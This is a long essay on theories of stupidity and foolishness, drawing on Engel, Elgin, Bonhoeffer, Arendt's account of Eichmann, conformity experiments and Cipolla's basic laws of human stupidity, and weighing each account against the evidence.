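In *The Epistemology of Stupidity*, Engel (2016) distinguishes stupidity from foolishness in terms of virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the qualities of the person who knows. Some virtue epistemologists focus on reliable abilities, such as a good memory, and others on character traits, such as intellectual honesty. Engel thinks that a theory of stupidity needs both. Stupidity proper is a defect in a person's competence or in how they exercise their judgement. Foolishness is a failure to appreciate the goal of inquiry, and it leads to indifference to the norms of belief, such as believing what is true and following the evidence. A stupid person is like an archer who misses because his aim is poor, while a foolish person is like one who misses because he is showing off and does not care where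 the arrow lands.

Engel doubts that the line between the two is this sharp, and there are at least two good reasons to agree. People who do not care whether they are right stop checking, and over the years they probably get worse at it. People who cannot tell strong evidence from weak have little reason to think evidence is worth anyone's trouble. The moralists went further and held that a sense of the value of truth is part of real intelligence, so the wit, however brilliant, has only part of real intelligence.

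The vice account challenges the first premise of the argument for the guarantee, that sound judgement consists in doing certain mental tasks well. Caring about the truth influences which tasks a person takes on and when they stop, rather than being another task like estimating a probability. A defender could reply that intelligent people tend to care more about truth because they find inquiry easier and more rewarding. That may be true, but it would be a contingent fact about people, and neither Mulligan nor Engel measured it.

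### Whether blame is fair

Calling a trait a vice usually implies that people deserve criticism for it, and perhaps blame. A brilliant polemicist might write whatever will hurt his opponents and never ask whether it is true. By Mulligan's standard he is a fool, however clever, and he closely resembles Malebranche's wit. If he wants only fame and gets it, Golob would class him with the successful cynics, who are not stupid. Mulligan and Engel hold instead that believing anything at all involves certain aims.

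Engel has an argument for this stronger claim. In *Qu'est-ce qu'une croyance juste ?*, a review of Engel's book on the vices of knowledge, Thébert (2019) describes Engel's view that people who rejected the norms of truth, knowledge and evidence could no longer have beliefs. If Engel is right, the polemicist must care about truth on some subjects. He believes that his train leaves at nine because he read it in the timetable, and he would be annoyed if the timetable were wrong. He therefore knows how to respect evidence and chooses not to when he writes. He cannot make himself care about truth by deciding to, but he can decide to check a claim before he publishes it, so blaming him seems fair.

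False beliefs alone do not make a diligent person foolish. A physician around 1800 might have read every authority, kept careful notes and still bled patients who would have done better without it. Neither Mulligan nor Engel would call this physician foolish, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for trusting the best knowledge of the time. But an observer could mistake diligence for concern about the truth. If the physician had recorded every recovery and explained away every death, he could have studied for long hours without caring whether bleeding worked. The judgement depends on whether he looked for evidence that might have shown he was wrong.

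The hardest case is a woman whose parents raised her in a closed doctrine, teaching her that outside books are full of lies and that doubt is a sin. She may care about truth as much as anyone and believe she already has it, in which case she is badly informed but not foolish. Or the teaching may have worked so well that she sees no point in inquiry. Then she has the vice, but she did nothing to acquire it and has never had a fair chance to overcome it.

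Her case shows that someone can have an intellectual vice without deserving blame for it. Her indifference is a defect, just as cowardice is even in someone whose childhood made them timid, and it will lead her to judge badly. If anyone deserves blame, it is the teachers, and perhaps not all of them, since some grew up in the same way. She might become responsible later, say when she has left home, has a library nearby and hears a friend raise an objection she cannot answer. Until then, Golob's public health approach suits her much better than reproach.

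These verdicts make blame depend partly on ability, since the polemicist deserves more blame because they could have done better. Musil would have urged caution. He observed that teachers treat a gifted but rebellious pupil more harshly than a dull one, and that courts condemn cleverly executed crimes especially severely. He suspected that this came from the resentment powerful people feel towards clever subordinates. Ability is therefore a reason to expect more of people on questions they could have answered, but it does not make all their mistakes moral failings.

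### Elgin on why stupid people may know more

Mulligan and Engel assume that knowledge is worth caring about. In *The epistemic efficacy of stupidity*, Elgin (1988) argues that knowledge, as the standard theories define it, is not a particularly valuable achievement. On those theories, stupid people may be better placed to know things than clever ones.

Catherine Elgin argues that theories of knowledge reward people who hold undemanding beliefs, because the theories share two assumptions that together have this effect. The first is that inquiry aims to accept as many truths and reject as many falsehoods as possible. The second is that the standard for accepting a belief cannot be too high, or nobody would know anything and the sceptic would win. She claims this holds for both externalist theories, in which a belief can count as knowledge because of facts the believer is unaware of, and internalist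 ones, in which it depends on what the believer can recognise as a reason.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Reliabilism, an externalist theory, treats a true belief as knowledge if a reliable method produced it. Suppose "reliable" means right at least 90% of the time. A beginner who can only tell ducks from other birds is right 98% of the time. An expert who notices more detail and tries to name the exact species is right 80% of the time. When both are right about the same bird, the beginner's belief that it is a duck counts as knowledge, but the expert's more informative belief about its species does not.

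The expert can also say "duck", and she will be right at least as often as the beginner, so she doesn't have to know less. But the theory gives her no credit for attempting the finer distinction, and she should stop trying if she wants a good record.

Coherentism, usually an internalist theory, justifies a belief by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs. The reply is weaker here. The beginner has few beliefs about birds and has not noticed anything odd about this one, so none of his beliefs conflicts with "that is a duck". The expert has read about hybrids, escaped ornamental species and decoys, and has noticed something odd about the bird's tail. This gives her reasons for doubt that the beginner lacks, and until she resolves them, her belief fits less well with her other beliefs.

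A coherentist could answer that a large body of beliefs that mostly agree is more coherent than a small one that agrees completely. This helps the expert, but it requires weighing how much a person understands as well as whether their beliefs conflict. Elgin similarly concludes that philosophers should study many kinds of intellectual excellence besides knowledge. The expert is the better inquirer because she sees distinctions the beginner misses and knows which questions to ask, even when this leaves her with fewer settled beliefs.

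Elgin criticizes a set of theories and does not claim that stupid people actually judge better, but her argument matters for Mulligan's view. If inquiry aims only at a good ratio of true beliefs to false ones, a person could meet that aim by believing little and never asking anything difficult, and it is hard to see why indifference to such an aim would be a vice. The fool's indifference is a serious fault only if inquiry also aims at understanding things that matter, which can require risking error.

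## Stupidity as giving up independent judgement to power: Bonhoeffer and Arendt

Foolishness as Mulligan describes it can occur under any government. Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a Lutheran pastor and theologian in the German resistance to Hitler, thought that stupidity spreads when somebody gains power. Musil had already noticed how readily people say "we" instead of "I", but Bonhoeffer went further and argued that political power can make quite capable people stupid.

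Bonhoeffer's argument takes up about two pages of "After Ten Years", an essay on what he and his friends had learned since the Nazis took over in 1933. The text in Broadleaf Books' *After Ten Years* is headed "turn of the year 1942-1943", months before the Gestapo arrested him in April 1943. Writers often say that he wrote it in prison, as Keathley (2024) does in *Would Bonhoeffer Think We Were Stupid?* This is an easy mistake to make because editors print the essay as the prologue to his *Letters and Papers from Prison*. According to Beliefnet's *The Lonely Resister* (2000), he addressed it at Christmas 1942 to Hans von Dohnanyi, Hans Oster and Eberhard Bethge. The Raven's *The Great Masquerade of Evil* adds that he expected to be arrested soon and hid a copy in the rafters of his home. The regime executed him in April 1945.

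The date affects the meaning because Bonhoeffer had by then joined a plot to kill Hitler and was writing for people who still had to decide what to do. When he says that persuasion is useless and liberation usually has to come from outside first, he very likely means overthrowing the regime.

### The argument of "On Stupidity"

Bonhoeffer calls stupidity "a more dangerous enemy of the good than malice". People can expose malice and, if necessary, stop it by force, and it leaves even the malicious a little uneasy. Protest, force and reasons have no effect on stupidity. Suppose a man believes that the police never arrest innocent people, and a neighbour tells him that they have arrested an innocent colleague. He calls it a rumour. When the colleague's wife confirms it, he says that one mistake proves nothing, and if the neighbour persists, he gets angry. He is entirely satisfied with himself,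 and in Bonhoeffer's view this makes him more dangerous than a policeman who knows that the colleague is innocent and has to hide it.

He then says that stupidity is a human defect, not an intellectual one. He and his friends had found, to their surprise, that some people with very agile minds were stupid and some slow people were far from stupid. An older translation, Bonhoeffer (1943), *After Ten Years*, has "moral" where the newer one has "human", which makes the defect sound more blameworthy.

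Because the surprise came in particular situations, Bonhoeffer inferred that people are seldom born stupid. Circumstances make them so, or they allow it to happen. He also thought that solitary people showed the defect less often than sociable ones, so he looked for a social cause and found it in power. Every strong upsurge of political or religious power, he wrote, "infects a large part of humankind with stupidity". He thought this was virtually a law: "The power of the one needs the stupidity of the other."

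In Bonhoeffer's account, people under the influence of rising power lose their inner independence and, "more or less consciously", stop trying to reach a position of their own, though their intellect does not suddenly fail. They may still be stubborn, which others can mistake for independence, but talking to them feels like dealing with slogans and catchwords, not with a person. Someone in this state can do any evil without seeing that it is evil.

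Bonhoeffer says little in this passage about why people give up their independence, but elsewhere in the essay he blames a German tradition of finding freedom and meaning in serving a task that came from above, without considering that the task might be evil. Jean-Paul Sartre's account of French colonialism offers another reason. As Marin (2018) explains in *Two Modes of Non-Thinking*, Sartre thought that colonists repeated phrases about the inferiority of the colonised that none of them had really thought through. The phrases held the colonists together as a community and made sense of what they were doing. A colonist who began to doubt them would have had to doubt his own position too, which helps explain why argument had little effect.

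If stupidity is a loss of independence, more information will not cure it. Bonhoeffer concluded that only "an act of liberation, not instruction" could do so, and that in most cases people must be freed outwardly before they can free themselves inwardly. The fall of a regime makes the inner change possible, but he believed only a responsible life before God could complete it. He found some consolation in this argument because it rules out the view that most people are stupid in all circumstances. Much depends on whether rulers expect to gain more from people's stupidity or from their independence and wisdom.

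Bonhoeffer disputes the third premise of the argument that intelligence guarantees sound judgement, that people who have the ability use it when it matters. A lawyer can go on drafting excellent contracts while letting the government decide whether its rule is just. The theologian Helmut Thielicke, who also lived through the Nazi years, thought that ability could make matters worse. In a passage in Christianity Today, he recalls that intelligent people had enough arguments to prove to themselves that what they feared was not true, and that they were better than simpler people at working out how to get ahead.

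Bonhoeffer and Arendt were perceptive witnesses, but they recorded impressions and did not collect quantitative data. Bonhoeffer's "law" rests mainly on one country over ten years. He also leaves it unclear whether power or stupidity comes first. Millions of Germans voted for Hitler before he could threaten or reward them, and if power needs the stupidity of others, some of that stupidity must have existed before the power did.

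### Arendt on Eichmann

Hannah Arendt, a German-born Jewish political theorist, came to a similar idea by watching Adolf Eichmann, the SS lieutenant colonel who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Israel tried him in Jerusalem in 1961. *Hannah Arendt im Gespräch mit Joachim Fest* (Ludz and Wild, 2007) recounts that Arendt reported on the trial for the New Yorker, attending for almost four weeks in the spring and another week in June, when Eichmann was testifying. Her book *Eichmann in Jerusalem* appeared in 1963. Public Seminar's *Arendt, Eichmann and Thoughtlessness* (2015) quotes its central claim, that "sheer thoughtlessness", which she called "by no means identical with stupidity", predisposed Eichmann to his crimes.

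She used the word "stupidity" differently a year later, in a radio interview with the journalist Joachim Fest. Eichmann was quite intelligent, she said, but he had an outrageous kind of stupidity, and this was what she had meant by "the banality of evil". She illustrated it with a story from the writer Ernst Jünger. A farmer who has been sent starving Russian prisoners tells Jünger that they are obviously subhuman, because they eat the pigs' food. He does not see that anyone starving would do the same. (Arendt was quoting from memory. In Jünger's diary the conversation takes place at a barber's, and the prisoners eat the dogs' food.) The farmer has all the facts he needs, and the conclusion is easy to draw, but he doesn't consider what it is like to be the prisoner.

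Arendt thought that Eichmann could almost never see anything from another person's point of view. Her best example, which Roger Berkowitz of Bard College's Hannah Arendt Center retells in The American Interest (2014), is Eichmann's account of his work in Vienna, where he forced Jews to emigrate and stripped them of their property. Eichmann remembered it as a joint effort in which the Nazis wanted the Jews to go, the Jews wanted to leave, and Jewish officials came to him to unburden their hearts. He kept to this story before the Israeli court that tried him.

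Taking other people's standpoint was part of good judgement for Kant too, and some scholars use this idea to interpret Arendt's account of Eichmann. Richard Wolin, a critic of Arendt quoted in Crooked Timber's *The Arendt Wars Continue* (2014), objects that she developed these Kantian ideas in earnest only around 1970. But in the 1964 interview she already quoted Kant's phrase about thinking in the place of everyone else. She also scorned Eichmann's claim to have lived by Kant's moral teaching, saying that in Kant's ethics all people must make the law for themselves and nobody has the right to obey.

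Arendt was inconsistent about whether Eichmann was unable or unwilling to think. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* she describes an inability, and Luban quotes a later essay in which she calls it a "quite authentic inability to think". But to Fest she spoke of an unwillingness to imagine what is going on with the other person. If Eichmann was unable to think, the second premise of the argument for the guarantee is false, because good judgement requires a skill that a clever person can lack. If he was unwilling, he had the skill but did not use it, which is a problem for the third premise instead and makes him easier to blame.

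Arendt comes closest to Bonhoeffer when she explains why Eichmann joined in. She thought he wanted to belong and to say "we", and that ideology played little part. People who act together enjoy the power it gives them, and she saw nothing wrong with that so long as they also deliberate, decide and take responsibility. A functionary enjoys the power without doing any of these things.

### Whether Eichmann was thoughtless

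The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth has shown that ideology played a large part in Eichmann's crimes. According to Tablet, she spent ten years on the archives for *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, including 29 hours of recordings from 1957, when Eichmann was living in Argentina under a false name and meeting regularly with Willem Sassen, a Dutch Nazi, and others. Stangneth told Beckerman, in *Taking the Banality Out of Evil*, that the group was working to bring National Socialism back to power. She said Eichmann's friends later used a cover story, in which a journalist met a stranger in a pub and got him talking over too many drinks. In the recordings Eichmann says that he regrets nothing and would have been satisfied if they had killed all 10.3 million Jews recorded in a wartime count. He calls himself a cautious bureaucrat with a fanatical warrior inside him.

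Stangneth concludes that Eichmann had a complete system of thought, and that in Jerusalem he pretended to be a cog when he had helped engineer the murders. His conduct in the autumn of 1944 supports this. Wolin, who attacks Arendt in the Jewish Review of Books' *The Banality of Evil*, points out that Eichmann defied an order from Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to stop deporting Jews from Hungary. A man who had only handed over his judgement to his superiors would have stopped. The regime was losing the war by then, so rising power cannot explain what he did either.

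Arendt's intelligence did not protect her from misjudging Eichmann. Stangneth's unkind explanation is that even a man of average intelligence can defeat a highly intelligent woman by using her wish to see her expectations fulfilled. Arendt had expectations of Eichmann four months before the trial, when she wrote in a letter quoted by Wolin that she looked forward to studying him in his "bizarre vacuousness". Formosa, in *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises*, notes that she had described thoughtlessness as a mass phenomenon in an earlier book. But Stangneth also says that almost everyone at the trial saw Eichmann as Arendt did. The correspondent of Germany's main Jewish newspaper called him a "pathetic weakling", and another German reporter called him a buffoon.

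Berkowitz replies that Arendt knew about the worst of the Argentine statements, because *Life* magazine had published long extracts in 1960, and still judged Eichmann thoughtless. On his reading, she saw Eichmann as an ideologue who needed a movement to give his life importance, not as a clerk who was only following orders. She thought he cared more about belonging to the movement and following its logic to the end than about the idea behind it. Eichmann himself said that he had dreaded a "leaderless and difficult individual life" without directives from anybody. Berkowitz concedes that Arendt was probably wrong to doubt that Eichmann ever believed in the movement's ideas. When an Israeli documentary used the original tapes in 2022, the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Eichmann Tapes are Discovered (Again)* (2022) made much the same argument, and added that Arendt might have said more about his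 antisemitism if she had seen all the interviews.

The recordings are not neutral evidence either, since Eichmann was a notorious boaster talking to admirers, and Stangneth herself says that he reinvented himself for each new audience. But his boasts in Buenos Aires fit what he did in Hungary, unlike his self-portrayal in Jerusalem as a modest clerk. Arendt's remark that ideology hardly mattered is therefore very hard to defend. Her claim that he could not see things from another person's standpoint still stands, since a convinced Nazi can have that failing too, but it now explains less because nearly every fanatic ignores how things look to the victims.

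The historian Christopher Browning concluded that Arendt had an important concept but the wrong example, which seems about right. Stangneth partly agrees. She calls the concept indispensable and says that Eichmann understood it all too well, because he knew that state crimes need large numbers of diligent people who do not ask about the bigger picture. If so, Eichmann is the powerful man in Bonhoeffer's sentence, who needs the stupidity of others. His case also gives little support to liberation from outside as a remedy, since he had not changed his mind at all twelve years after the regime fell.

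### The Nuremberg scores

Before the main Nuremberg trial of 1945–46, the American army psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave 21 of the Nazi leaders facing trial a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, then one of the most widely used intelligence tests. The Vintage News (2016) gives their average score as 128, the lowest score classed as "very superior", a level that about 2.2% of the population reached.

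| Defendant | Role | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Hjalmar Schacht | President of the central bank | 143 |
| Arthur Seyss-Inquart | Ruler of the occupied Netherlands | 141 |
| Hermann Göring | Head of the air force | 138 |
| Albert Speer | Armaments minister | 128 |
| Rudolf Hess | Hitler's deputy in the party | 120 |
| Ernst Kaltenbrunner | Head of the security police | 113 |
| Julius Streicher | Publisher of an antisemitic newspaper | 106 |

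All 21 defendants had IQ scores above the population average of 100, with Schacht's the highest and Streicher's the lowest, according to the list in History Room (2021). The tribunal's records, in an extract on PHDN, also cite Gilbert's finding that Hess's intelligence was normal and in some respects above average.

If planning a war of conquest and mass murder counts as bad judgement, these scores provide many counterexamples to the strict version of the guarantee. They are almost no evidence for or against the looser version, that intelligence strongly predicts good judgement. Able people are more likely to reach high office under any government, so an average of 128 among ministers and commanders is unsurprising. To find out whether intelligence made Germans more or less likely to support Hitler, somebody would have had to test supporters and opponents from similar backgrounds. The resistance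 also included able people, such as Bonhoeffer. The defendants differed from one another too, and the tribunal acquitted Schacht.

The scores are also hard to use as a test of Bonhoeffer's account, because it is mainly about people who submit to power and Göring spoke to Gilbert as someone who used it. In Gilbert (1947), *The Nuremberg Diary*, he says that ordinary people never want war, but that leaders can always bring them round just by telling them they are under attack and denouncing the pacifists as unpatriotic. Göring believed this worked in any country, including democracies. He agreed with Bonhoeffer about how power works, and his own failing looks more like malice than stupidity.

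### Experiments on group pressure

Psychologists have tested part of Bonhoeffer's claim in experiments. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the subject's turn. On those rounds Asch's 123 subjects gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people, mostly students, at the University of Bern. Each sat with five others who lied on six rounds out of ten. The subjects went along with them on those rounds 33% of the time, but made almost no mistakes when the others told the truth.

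Half the subjects earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer, which lowered their error rate to 25% but did not remove the effect. Franzen and Mader then asked everyone five political questions. The five confederates answered yes to some and no to the rest, and reversed these answers for a randomly chosen group of subjects.

| Should these have more power or freedom? | Subjects saying yes when the group said yes | Subjects saying yes when the group said no |
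|---|---|---|
| Swiss federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| Employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

On average, the group's answer shifted the share of subjects who said yes by 38 percentage points. The questions were mild, and many subjects had probably never thought much about them.

Franzen and Mader also tested whether intelligence helps people resist the group. Their subjects attempted six pattern puzzles from an intelligence test, and the scores had no statistically significant relation to how often they gave in. Men gave about a quarter of a wrong answer fewer for each additional puzzle they solved, but the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance. Earlier results were mixed. In the 1950s Richard Crutchfield found that more competent people conformed less, but he had only 50 subjects and relied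 on his staff's opinion of their competence. Of two later studies that used school performance, one found no link and the other found that high achievers conformed less. Six puzzles are a crude measure, and any real connection is harder to detect among students than in the whole population. Intelligence may give some protection, but these studies give no reason to think it gives much. The only personality trait that Franzen and Mader found clearly linked to resisting the group was openness to new ideas and experiences.

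*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) describes another experiment relevant to Bonhoeffer's claim that reasons fall on deaf ears. Participants gave their opinion on a local political issue. Some then read information that contradicted it, and 8% of them changed their minds. Others discussed the issue face to face with a group for 30 to 45 minutes, and 38% of them changed their minds. The study had only 58 participants, and a discussion can contain good arguments as well as pressure. Still, it suggests that people who ignore a fact when they read it may give way to it in a group discussion.

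The people in these groups were strangers with no power to punish or promote the subjects. A subject who gave a wrong answer aloud may also have known which line was longer, whereas Bonhoeffer was describing people who come to believe the slogans. Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale are closer to what Bonhoeffer described because an authority gave the orders. An experimenter told people to give another person electric shocks they thought might be lethal, and most of them largely obeyed. Milgram thought this supported Arendt. She disagreed because he treated obedience as a reason to hold people less responsible, while she held that in politics "obedience and support are the same".

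### Whether solitary people are less prone

Bonhoeffer's remark about solitary people is an observation about his acquaintances, and the evidence for it is thin. If groups cause conformity, people who spend less time in groups should have fewer occasions to conform. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* also reports that political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group than when it was made up of outsiders. Someone with few loyalties would therefore escape some of the pressure to conform.

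However, Franzen and Mader found that extraverts gave in no more often than introverts. They cite an earlier study with the same result, in which 102 female students had to rate unfunny cartoons in public. Extraversion is only a rough stand-in for what Bonhoeffer meant, since an introvert may follow a close circle of friends in everything.

Arendt's account of Eichmann suggests almost the opposite of Bonhoeffer's remark. Berkowitz concludes from it that modern evil starts with lonely people whose lives lack meaning and who give themselves completely to a movement. The two views are compatible if solitude and loneliness have different effects. Someone who hates being alone may accept a movement's slogans for company, while someone who likes living alone has little to gain from joining. None of these studies measured that difference.

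In the same essay, Bonhoeffer criticises people who flee from public life into private virtue and have to shut their eyes to the injustice around them. He says he reached the essay's conclusions together with a circle of like-minded friends, and he writes gratefully of the trust between them. His own independence of judgement seems to have depended on a small group whose members could disagree with the government in front of one another.

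### Using the account to dismiss opponents

The passage is dangerous when read by someone who is sure of being right. Bonhoeffer writes that some people are beyond argument and that trying to persuade them is "senseless and dangerous". Most people can find all the symptoms he lists, which are ignoring inconvenient facts, self-satisfaction and a quick temper, in someone they disagree with. A reader who stops listening for this reason will soon have the same symptoms. Răpcianu (2024), in *The Power of the One Needs the Stupidity of the Other*, sums up the theory by calling "imbecility" the greatest evil society has to confront. The word suggests a lack of intelligence, but Bonhoeffer rejected that definition of stupidity.

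Bonhoeffer saw part of the danger. The next section of his essay warns against contempt for humanity, because those who despise others fall into their opponents' worst error, and because "nothing of what we despise in another is itself foreign to us". His consolation supports the same warning, since if stupidity depends on circumstances, the accuser could become stupid too. But he gives no method for telling who is stupid and who merely disagrees. The Raven's essay describes this difficulty. A reasonable person can go wrong by treating every influential view as worth discussing, and a fanatic by discussing only his own, so people have to judge for themselves which views deserve an answer, without a rule to settle it.

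Bonhoeffer's account of slogans suggests a partial test, which is whether a person's opinion changes with the leader's when there is no new information. Suppose a party member has defended a peace treaty for years as the only decent policy. The leader abandons it, and the same day the party member calls the treaty a betrayal, as confidently as he once defended it. His opinion depended on the leader. An opponent who still supported the treaty might be wrong, and frustrating to argue with, but would not be stupid in Bonhoeffer's sense. The test works only when leaders change their positions, and people have to apply it to their own side as well.

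### Excusing people who chose their side

If power makes people stupid and turns them into mindless tools, it may seem unfair to blame them for what they do. Wolin makes a similar objection to Arendt. He argues that by calling the evil banal, she played down the murderers' guilt and attributed the killing to bureaucracy or mass society rather than to men who wanted to kill Jews. He quotes the historian Walter Laqueur's complaint that in her account "the evildoer disappears".

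Wolin is wrong about what Arendt wanted. She wrote in the book that Eichmann deserved to hang. She and Fest also argued that the real excuse was to see Hitler and his men as demons. Many Germans preferred that view after the war, because a person who gives in to the devil seems much less guilty than one who gives in to somebody as ordinary as Eichmann. But Wolin is right that others could use Arendt's idea as an excuse. Eichmann himself claimed in court to have been a small cog, and a public that believed in banal functionaries was more likely to believe him.

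Bonhoeffer leaves some room for blame, though less than one might want. He says that people "allow this to happen to them" and give up their independence more or less consciously, which implies that some of them could have refused. He also thinks the man of duty, who leaves responsibility to whoever gives the orders, will eventually do his duty to the devil as well. But he asks his friends to regard people less by what they do than by what they suffer. This is a generous way to judge a frightened shopkeeper who repeats what he hears on the radio, but it is far too generous to Eichmann, who joined the party as an adult in the early 1930s, rose through it by his own efforts and carried on when his superior told him to stop.

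## Stupidity as harm to others without gain: Cipolla

Bonhoeffer and Arendt asked what happens in the minds of people who stop judging for themselves, whereas the economic historian Carlo Cipolla defined stupidity by its results. He wrote his short essay *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity* (Cipolla, 2011) in English and had it printed privately in 1976 under the imprint "Mad Millers". An Italian translation became a bestseller in 1988. The essay is a joke in the form of a scientific treatise, with numbered laws, graphs and a Greek letter, σ, for the share of stupid people in any population. Its one serious idea is that a stupid act harms other people and brings no gain to the person who does it.

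### The plane and the five laws

Cipolla places every action on a graph. The horizontal axis shows what Tom, the person who acts, gains or loses, and the vertical axis shows what Dick, or a whole group of other people, gains or loses. Satisfaction and distress count as well as money. Each person's gain or loss is judged by that person's own values. If Tom enjoys hitting Dick on the head, he can't count the blow as a gain for Dick just by claiming that Dick enjoyed it too. The axes divide the graph into four fields.

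| Field | Actor | Others | Cipolla's illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | Gains | Gain | Tom and Dick trade a healthy pig at a fair price |
| Helpless | Loses | Gain | Tom willingly buys a sick pig from Dick |
| Bandit | Gains | Lose | Tom gets Dick's pig by threatening violence |
| Stupid | Loses, or gains nothing | Lose | Tom bumps into a ladder, Dick falls off it and a brick lands on Tom's head |

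The labels describe results and not abilities. A slow farmer who trades fairly acts intelligently in Cipolla's sense, and a brilliant swindler is a bandit. The five laws, slightly shortened, are:

1. Everyone always underestimates the number of stupid people.
2. Whether someone is stupid is independent of everything else about them.
3. A stupid person causes losses to others while gaining nothing and perhaps losing too.
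4. Other people always underestimate the harm that stupid people can do, and forget that dealing with them is a costly mistake.
5. A stupid person is the most dangerous type of person, more dangerous than a bandit.

Only the third law is a definition. The others are claims about the world and could be false even if the definition is good.

### The perfect bandit

Cipolla treats a society's welfare as the sum of its members' gains and losses. If a thief takes £100 and does no other damage, his gain equals his victim's loss and the total stays the same. Cipolla calls him a perfect bandit, because he moves wealth without destroying any. If all the members of a society robbed one another in regular turns, they would end up where they started. A stupid act always lowers the total, because other people lose something and the actor gains nothing.

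Cipolla thinks most bandits destroy more than they gain, like generals who cause vast destruction in return for a medal, though a few gain more than their victims lose. Perissi and Bardi (2021), in *The 6th Law of Stupidity*, argue that perfect bandits, whose gains equal their victims' losses, cannot exist. They describe bandits and victims with the equations that ecologists use for foxes and rabbits. Foxes never turn everything they take from rabbits into more foxes, and a bandit who wasted nothing would break the laws of thermodynamics. Their argument holds for energy but not for value as Cipolla counts it, because a thief may prize a stolen painting more than its owner did.

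### Classing people by their averages

Cipolla admits that most people behave inconsistently, so he places a person on the graph by the weighted average of their acts. He does not say how to choose the weights. Suppose someone does three equally important things.

| Act | Actor | Others | Total | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | −10 | −8 | Bandit |
| Second | −1 | −4 | −5 | Stupid |
| Third | 0 | −6 | −6 | Stupid |
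| Average | +0.33 | −6.67 | −6.33 | Bandit |

Two of the three acts are stupid, but one small gain puts the average just inside the bandit field. If the first act had brought the actor 1 instead of 2, the average gain would have been zero and the same person would have counted as stupid. Since private satisfaction is a gain, whether a person counts as stupid can depend on how much he enjoyed himself. Averages can also hide the stupid acts of useful people, so the definition works better for acts than for people. Someone with nine acts at (+1, +1) and one at (−2, −8) averages (+0.7, +0.1), which is in the intelligent field.

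The example also counts against the fifth law, because the bandit's act does more total damage than either of the stupid ones. Cipolla's separate argument for that law is that people can foresee what a bandit will do and prepare for it, whereas a stupid person attacks without any plan. But he also says that stupid people are far more consistent than everyone else. If a man reliably harms whoever deals with him, others can learn to avoid him, even if they cannot guess what he will do next.

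### Bad luck, punishment and failed policies

In *The Power of Stupidity, Part Two*, the Italian writer Giancarlo Livraghi (1997) argues that judging stupidity by its results bases the verdict on facts and directs attention to what matters, the damage. This approach also excuses harmless silliness. Friends who laugh at a childish joke may look stupid to a bystander, but they count as intelligent as long as they enjoy it more than it annoys anyone else.

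Bad luck is a harder problem for Cipolla's definition, which classifies actions by their results. Paulos's advice to family and friends to buy WorldCom shares counts as stupid because the price fell. If the shares had recovered, the same advice, given for the same bad reasons, would have counted as intelligent. The definition also unfairly counts a careful driver as stupid if she skids on ice that nobody could have seen and injures herself and a cyclist.

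People seem to consider both consequences and responsibility when they call an act stupid. In *What is stupid?*, Aczel, Palfi and Kekecs (2015) asked 154 Hungarian students to rate short stories, most of them about real acts that somebody had called stupid. They rewrote six stories to change how responsible the actor was, and another six to change how serious the consequences were. Their estimates imply that students called the act stupid about 56% of the time when the consequences were negligible and 80% when they were serious. The figures were about 61% when the actor's responsibility was low and 75% when it was high. The first result is consistent with Cipolla's focus on harm, though Aczel and colleagues point out that judging decisions by their outcomes is a well-known bias.

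Other results fit his definition less well. In 179 cases, 5.4% of all "stupid" verdicts, the student thought the act had no serious consequences for anyone. In one of these stories, students celebrated their exam results by climbing in and out of a ground-floor window. Only 18 verdicts of "stupid" came from students who thought the actor bore no responsibility. Students also rated confident ignorance as more stupid than absent-mindedness, even after the researchers controlled for responsibility and consequences.

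One could repair the definition by counting only the results that the actor should have expected. Paulos would then count as stupid whatever the share price did, and the driver would not. But somebody would have to decide what each of them should have expected, which brings back the questions about the mind that Cipolla had avoided.

Punishing wrongdoers is another difficult case. In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016) had people play an online game in which one player could steal 20 cents from another, who could then pay 10 cents to take 30 from the first. Counted in cents, punishing a thief scores (−10, −30), well inside the stupid category. If the victim's satisfaction is worth more than 10 cents, the punishment becomes banditry. If "others" also includes three people who each keep 20 cents because the fine deters the thief, others are 30 cents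 better off overall. The punisher, at (−10, +30), is then classed as helpless, which is an odd label for someone who knowingly paid to uphold a rule.

Whether an act counts as stupid also depends on when one assesses its gains and losses, and Cipolla gives no rule for choosing that time. According to *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, the losses from punishment sometimes outweigh the benefits of the cooperation it encourages, but groups that play together for longer are likely to benefit. A later assessment can also make an act look worse. Perissi and Bardi call industries such as whaling stupid because they ruin themselves by destroying a resource that grows back too slowly, although whalers may do well for years first.

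Sincere policies that fail raise a problem about motives. Imagine a minister who caps the price of bread to help the poor. Bakers close, the poor go hungry and she loses office, so she has acted stupidly. If voters had re-elected her before the shortage began, she might have been a bandit, though her plan and good intentions were the same. Cipolla measures gains and losses by the actor's own values, so her distress at the hunger counts as a loss and moves her towards the stupid category. A cynic who wanted only votes would have no such loss. Golob would not call the successful cynic stupid either, but would ask whether the minister lacked a usable concept of how prices work before calling her stupid. Under Cipolla's definition, even a studious physician who collected a fee for bleeding his patients was a bandit if the bleeding harmed them.

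### Whether stupidity is inborn and evenly spread

Cipolla writes that people are stupid "in the same way one is red-haired", by nature and not because of their culture, whereas Bonhoeffer believed that circumstances make people stupid. Cipolla's evidence is a joke about academics. He claims to have studied universities all over the world and found the same fraction σ of stupid people among manual workers, office staff, students, professors and even Nobel laureates. He gives no figures and justifies this with his first law, which implies that any number he named would be too low.

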